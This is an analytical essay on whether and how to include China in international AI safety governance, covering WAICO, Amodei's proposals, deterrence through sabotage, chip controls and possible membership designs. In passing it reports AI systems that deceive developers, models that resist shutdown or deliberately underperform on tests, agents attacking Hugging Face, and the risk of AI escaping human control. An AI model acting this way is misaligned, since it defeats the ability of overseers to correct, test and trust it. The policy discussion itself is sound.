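Britain invited China early, to the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, calls that decision politically difficult but correct. He argues that some dangers are the same whoever builds the model, because no government wants terrorists to get help with a biological weapon or wants its armed forces to use a system that deceives its developers. Rules that only Western countries accept can't restrain a developer in Beijing, so they leave part of the danger in place.

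Singer would begin with three steps that Chinese and Western scientists jointly recommended. Governments would prepare together for AI emergencies, agree on a level of risk above which developers may not build or release a model, and pay for independent research on verification. But he wants Britain to check technical exchanges for anything that could improve Chinese AI, and he sees no basis for joint rules on what chatbots may say, since Chinese law requires them to reflect socialist values.

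The other half of the case is that an excluded power will set up its own bodies. In *Can't leave China out of AI*, Li and Li (2024), scholars at Chinese universities, explained that China stayed out of the Seoul agreement on safety institutes to keep its distance from norms made mainly in the West. They described China as a rule-maker that no longer simply follows others, and noted that more than 140 countries had backed its UN resolution on AI capacity building. A government that sees itself this way probably won't want to sign rules that others have already written. China proposed its own body, WAICO, eight months after the paper appeared.

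But exclusion can't be the whole reason for WAICO. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that China's foreign ministry was already supporting UN talks about an international AI institution in October 2023, shortly before China accepted the invitation to Bletchley. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work. China would probably have wanted a body outside Western control in any case. An earlier invitation might have given it a reason to bring its testing experts to the Network as well.

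Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), but they have no common benchmark. It is still early enough to invite Chinese developers to help write one. They may find it easier to accept than a benchmark that American companies have already agreed among themselves.

### Allies first

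Many international organisations start with a few members and expand. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue that cooperation ends up deeper when the states that most want it begin alone and admit the others in order of willingness than when nearly everyone joins at once.

An example with three states shows how voting can produce this result. A and B want every developer to test a new model for ten weeks before release, while C wants four weeks. The body works by consensus. If all three found it together, C can hold out for four weeks, because A and B prefer that to no rule. If A and B start alone, they choose ten weeks, and C must then accept the rule or stay out. If C joins, it can't lower the requirement without their consent, so the three states end up with ten weeks of testing instead of four.

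The advantage depends on how members can change the rules. Suppose B prefers five weeks but has compromised with A on eight. If a simple majority can change the rule, B and C will vote for five as soon as C joins. Founders who plan to admit a reluctant state should therefore make their rules hard to weaken before they let it in.

They also need C to want to join. In many organisations, outsiders miss benefits that members give each other. An AI developer outside a testing agreement also misses some benefits, but it gains time. If A and B test each release for ten weeks, C does no testing, and each release has to wait for the one before, C gains ten weeks with every release. After three releases, C would have closed a seven-month lead.

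Waiting means less testing in the meantime, even if C eventually joins. Suppose C releases four models a year and tests them only if it belongs to the body. Over five years, an early agreement on four weeks of testing per model would produce 80 weeks of testing in C. A ten-week rule that C accepts after two years would produce 120 weeks. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance that C will join later is above two-thirds. That chance depends on what the founders can offer and whether they insist on something in return. The Nuclear Suppliers Group largely failed to insist on anything in return when it admitted China.

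Dario Amodei proposed a version of the allies-first approach in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In his "entente", a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and slow its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported the coalition. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated until even they were better off giving up the contest and accepting the same deal, so China could join at the end, on terms that others had set.

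Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, keeps the same order but now wants developers to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his two reasons: AI has begun to help build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. His plan starts with outside evaluators working permanently inside each company. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones only in the third step.

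In 2024 Amodei saw the lead as a way to make adversaries give up, and in 2026 he also sees it as time that American companies can use to work on safety. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He still wants to restrict China's access to chips and prevent distillation, so that China doesn't overtake them during the slowdown. An agreement with China would be more valuable under the new plan than the old one, because without an agreement the companies can slow down only while their lead lasts.

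Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a grave danger. He points to a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. He concedes that the study didn't cover political leaders, and that the case for chip controls may be sound. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* raises a related problem, the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which then arms itself. An entente that seeks military superiority could easily provoke this reaction.

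### Keeping the lead, or threatening to sabotage the rival

Others see little reason to plan for China's entry while the United States is ahead. Anthropic argued in its paper on how the rivalry might look in 2028 that democracies have to lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules for everyone. On this view, the West's main task is to avoid wasting its advantage. Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate for Anthropic that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the most important factor under American control that could let China close the gap. If he is right, making a concession on chips to get China to attend a meeting would be a very bad trade.

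Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that dialogue could help the US and Chinese governments understand the risks and build some confidence, VOA reports. But he sees little room for deeper cooperation while China believes it can catch up. A government that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept limits that would preserve its rival's lead.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect that if one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first by hacking it and as a last resort by bombing its data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They argue against a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence because China would have every reason to attack it. They also want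 both countries to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and the United States to make more of its own chips.

Deterrence needs no trust and would restrain the stronger state as well as the weaker one, which is an advantage over an agreement that either side can leave. But, as Barnett and Scher point out, deterrence is stable only if each side can see the other's projects, and a seven-megawatt data centre would be easy to miss. The two governments would also have to know which projects would provoke an attack, or one might bomb an ordinary training run. They would need a reliable line to each other and a way to clear up false alarms, so deterrence would still require some of what a partnership offers.

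### How do the offers look from Beijing?

A Chinese official might see Amodei's plan as a request to stay behind. American companies would slow down while Washington kept the chip controls, and China would join the agreement after the democracies had written it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to exclude China from global AI governance and preserve an American monopoly. A governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai had examined an earlier Amodei essay for the commercial and political interests behind its safety proposals. Rules that hold back Chinese competitors would indeed help Anthropic's business, though this doesn't make its safety arguments wrong.

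Chip controls are the main complaint. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. Alvin Graylin found that tariffs had faded as a concern. The most common request he heard was for Washington to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists, which people there presented as an easy sign of goodwill. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying for this, while Huawei has accepted that it will stay on the lists.

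Several of them told Graylin that if Washington cared about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories have more compute, because a laboratory short of chips cuts testing first. They may be right, but anyone who wants more chips has a reason to make this argument, and a laboratory could just as well spend the extra compute on a stronger model. Washington could test the claim by offering compute that Chinese developers may use only for safety tests, on servers that someone else controls.

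The Chinese side also doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. The American chip rule of November will not have helped.

Beijing may soon adopt restrictions like those it objects to. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to stop publishing weights, so they may not yet have known about the proposal, or the government may still have been divided. If China did close its models, outsiders would lose their best way of checking them. That would strengthen the case for a formal arrangement but also make it harder to verify.

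### Does China take catastrophic risk seriously?

Chinese leaders do talk about the dangers of AI. In July 2026, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early-warning and emergency systems that keep AI under human control. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that reckless competition between countries would end in a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI, which collected these statements, wants an international agreement, so it had no reason to look for contrary ones.

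Technical documents are somewhat better evidence than speeches because officials use them to write rules. China's cybersecurity standards committee warned in the third version of its AI safety framework, issued in September 2026, that AI was beginning to speed up its own improvement and that this might outpace human control. The framework also covered reports of models that resist shutdown or deliberately do badly on tests. Singer points out that a major Communist Party policy decision in 2024 had already called for a system to oversee AI safety, and that a study guide Xi helped edit tied the subject to national security.

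The evidence from the laboratories is much less encouraging. Graylin found that developers treat safety as obeying the government's rules, which they already find burdensome. He reports that regulators mostly use "safety" to mean controlling information. Few people he met thought much about biological or chemical misuse, and the laboratories gave little priority to loss of control.

Paul Triolo attended the same conference and came away more hopeful. He called Xi's safety remarks groundbreaking and took them as a signal that China's growing safety community now deserves serious attention. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which now tests models and AI agents throughout their development, also impressed him. But the laboratory also builds its own models, and Triolo saw little public evidence that it can make Alibaba or DeepSeek hand over theirs.

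The two accounts are consistent if concern has reached senior politicians and safety researchers but not yet the companies. Inviting the researchers would then bring in people who already agree, while the developers carried on as before. A more convincing sign of concern would be a Chinese regulator delaying a model because it might escape control, rather than because of its political content. For now, Graylin thinks Beijing will be more receptive to proposals about hackers and weapons than to proposals about runaway AI.

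American commitment is also uneven. Amodei's rivals at OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported his call to slow down, but Trump rejected it. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why a Chinese company should slow down when the American president doesn't want American companies to.

### On what terms could the United States join a Chinese-led body?

Graylin suggests that Washington seek observer status in WAICO, help with its technical work on evaluation standards, and try to connect its programmes with the UN secretary-general's proposed fund for AI in poorer countries. This is not American policy. He agrees with critics that China wants WAICO to set standards and make other countries dependent on it. But the work is mostly training and access to computing, and Xi has promised 5,000 training places over five years. Graylin thinks a boycott would leave that work to China.

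His critics could answer that American participation would make Chinese rules on political content look more respectable. Washington could reduce this risk by joining only the work on testing and stating in writing that it does not endorse any rules on speech. It would also want to see draft standards early and to have no duty to supply chips or open its models. It would have no vote, and if American officials find that humiliating, Beijing might feel the same way about the same offer from the Network.

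The two offers could be combined, with Washington sending observers to WAICO and Chinese institutions observing the Network, so that neither government had to accept a junior role alone. Neither side would give up much, so the swap would be weak evidence of either side's intentions.

### Two designs for a partial place

Adan and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, drew up membership tiers that leave room for the Chinese government itself as an associate. They meant this tier mainly for countries new to AI safety, but thought it could also suit a capable country that the core members were reluctant to work with closely. An associate would have to share relevant information of its own in return for its place in the working groups. Core members could still limit tests with national-security implications to countries that already share intelligence.

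Their most useful suggestion for a rival may be a temporary project. A group might, for example, spend a year writing a test with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. If the work went badly, the trouble would end with the project, and members wouldn't have to expel anyone. They would also know more before offering anything permanent.

Asia Society starts from the existing talks between Washington and Beijing. It expects one or two years of work to produce several connected channels rather than a single treaty. Technical bodies, supervised by security and diplomatic officials, would compare tests. The two governments would begin with risks that both recognise, such as hacking and biological misuse.

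Staffing would be awkward on both sides. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has the president's confidence but a small staff, so he would need CAISI's testers. But in April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. On the Chinese side, Asia Society would look beyond the diplomats to people such as Zeng Yi, who runs a safety institute in Beijing, and it regards his inclusion as a sign to watch for. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also has testing skills, but Washington has put it on an export blacklist.

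The choice of first topic matters too. Hacking is urgent, but Chinese operations against American infrastructure make it sensitive. Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be easier to start with, because neither country wants such weapons to spread. The US Department of Energy also has relevant experience, because it has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear dangers in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

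The table compares the designs. The last two columns are judgements, since nobody has tried any of these arrangements with a rival AI power.

| Design | What the partner gains | What it can block | What it loses by cheating | Would it survive a crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China as an associate of the Network | A voice in working groups and some shared results | Nothing formally | Future access, if the core members agree to withdraw it | Perhaps as a formal status, but members could stop inviting it to meetings |
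| Chinese institutions as observers | A part in particular projects | Nothing | The next project, though the government itself loses little | More likely than official talks, unless either government bans contact |
| US–China dialogue with technical staff | Direct answers from the other government's experts | Any joint decision | The other side's warnings and test methods | Only if the staff can keep talking when ministers stop |
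| United States as an observer in WAICO | Early sight of standards and contact with its members | Nothing | Access it hardly needs | Probably not, since leaving would cost it little |

None of these losses would deter a state that thought a secret project could win the race, but they might deter it from hiding an accident or misreporting a test. Losing the dialogue is the most promising deterrent of the four, because each government would lose something it couldn't easily get elsewhere. The dialogue is also the easiest of the four for one angry president to stop, so Asia Society proposes giving the work to permanent technical staff. That approach helped the American and Soviet navies, whose officers kept meeting through years of poor relations. However, those officers had a set of agreed rules to discuss, and the AI staff would at first have none.

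An associate place in the Network has the opposite strengths. No single leader could shut the Network down, and China could still talk to other members if it fell out with Washington. But the more members there are, the less they will want to share with China present.

### Which facts divide the two sides?

Much of the dispute is about whether time favours the United States. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent, according to The Korea Times. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that an analysis cited by Anthropic puts Huawei's output at only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The national figures cover chips already installed, many of them American, while the Huawei figures compare the output of two companies.

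If Huawei is falling behind that fast, the United States will have more to offer in two years, so waiting makes sense. Graylin's contacts agreed that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind. But he found Chinese developers training their best models on Nvidia chips in other countries, and he cites projections made for Congress that China will produce its own equivalent of Nvidia's H200 in 2028. An offer of chips would be worth much less to China after that. He concludes that the controls impose real costs but that tightening them further will achieve less and less.

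Analysts also disagree about how much a lead is worth. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. If a small advantage wouldn't, both governments are closer to the game in which racing alone has a payoff of 3 than to the one in which the payoff is 5, and an early offer of assurance could be enough.

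A small offer could settle whether China would give anything in return. Graylin proposes conditionally taking a few of the less sensitive Chinese companies off the American lists, alongside a common vocabulary for incidents and tests that both countries recognise. He accepts the sceptics' point that Beijing would give up little by taking such steps. He judges them by whether they improve on the present and give each side something new to check. Washington could put a company back on the list if China broke the conditions, but it could not take back any chips the company had bought in the meantime.
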